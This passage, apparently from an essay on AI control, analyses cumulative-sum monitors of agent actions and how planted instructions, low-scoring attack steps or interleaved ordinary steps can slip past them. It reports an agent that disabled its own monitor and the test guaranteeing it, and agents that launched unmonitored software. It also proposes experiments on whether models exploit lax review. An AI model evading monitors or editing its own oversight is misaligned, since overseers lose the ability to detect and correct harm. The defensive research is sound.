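Here the score measures how suspicious the latest event is, and k is a typical score for harmless events. Suppose k is 0.43 and a single event triggers the alarm if it scores 0.5. Ten events that score 0.48 each stay below the alarm, but each adds 0.05 to the total, which reaches 0.5. Because the total never falls below zero, a long run of harmless events can't offset later suspicious ones, just as clamping λ prevents this in CCO.

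But if the scores are 0.42, the total stays at zero no matter how long the attack lasts. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, found both outcomes in tests that spread planted instructions across a task. When the instructions led towards leaking a code repository, the planted text raised the total by more than harmless insertions did in 17 of 24 comparisons. In a broader set of file and download tasks, the planted text didn't raise the total at all, because the detector gave attacks and harmless events nearly the same scores. The favourable result is fragile because the 24 comparisons come from only four attacks and six harmless cases.

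Even when the scores rise, an agent could mix harmful steps with ordinary ones. If ordinary steps score 0.40, each subtracts 0.03 from the cumulative sum and each suspicious step adds 0.05, so five ordinary steps cancel three suspicious ones. The cumulative sum then limits how fast harm can happen but doesn't stop it.

An overseer can add up quantities more reliably than it can add up suspicion. Eleven payments of $910 total $10,010 however innocent each one looks, and the overseer can count exported records or deleted files in the same way. It should keep the count by recipient or account as well as by task, because otherwise the agent could reset it by starting a new task. This works only for countable harm, so it wouldn't catch a single subtle vulnerability in a patch.

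### Keeping the scheduler out of reach

None of these measures helps if the agent can edit the system that applies them. The GPT-6 Astra agent could change both the monitor and the test meant to guarantee monitoring. According to Zorz, OpenAI has since given Auto-review, the model that reviews its coding agents' requests, specific instructions to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. It was already supposed to block attempts to bypass security measures, so a general instruction had not been enough.

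Better instructions still depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate (a safety case) for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. A launch system that blocked unmonitored software from starting would be a stronger safeguard, provided the agent had no permission to change it. Anything an agent launches should also start under at least as much scrutiny as the agent itself, which would address the cases in which monitored agents started unmonitored software.

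These restrictions will make some legitimate work fail. For example, an agent that has to match reference code that has no monitor can't do so if the system requires one. That failure is useful because the user learns of the conflict and can decide what to do. Engineers who maintain the monitoring need a way to change it, and requiring a second person's approval would prevent an agent from using that route.

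### Measuring how far models exploit leniency

To measure how much models exploit lenient settings, researchers would need to vary what an agent believes about scrutiny and keep everything else the same. They could randomly assign copies of the same task to three groups. Tasks in the first group would include a notice that someone will review the agent's actions, those in the second a notice that nobody will, and those in the third an unrelated notice of the same length. They would record everything in all three groups and make sure no action could do real damage.

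The tasks should come from real work, since models may recognise artificial ones. Some should include a forbidden shortcut that makes the work much easier, because in Zou's data the gap was large only when polluters had a strong reason to respond. The researchers should also check whether the agents believed the notices. If models learn that "nobody will review this" usually appears in experiments, the notice may have the opposite effect.

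If agents broke the rules in 5% of sessions when they expected review and 10% when they did not, about 430 sessions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a relative gap of 1.6%, like the average in Zou's study, would take around 1.2 million sessions in each condition. A null result from a few hundred sessions would therefore rule out only a large effect.

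Agents with memory need a longer test. Researchers could check every sixth action in one group and check each action with a one-in-six chance in another, while recording all actions in both. If violations in the first group clustered on the unchecked actions, the agents would have learned the schedule and used it. Repeating the comparison with a harmless event on the same cycle, such as a routine status message, would show whether the agents were responding to the checks or just to the regular timing.
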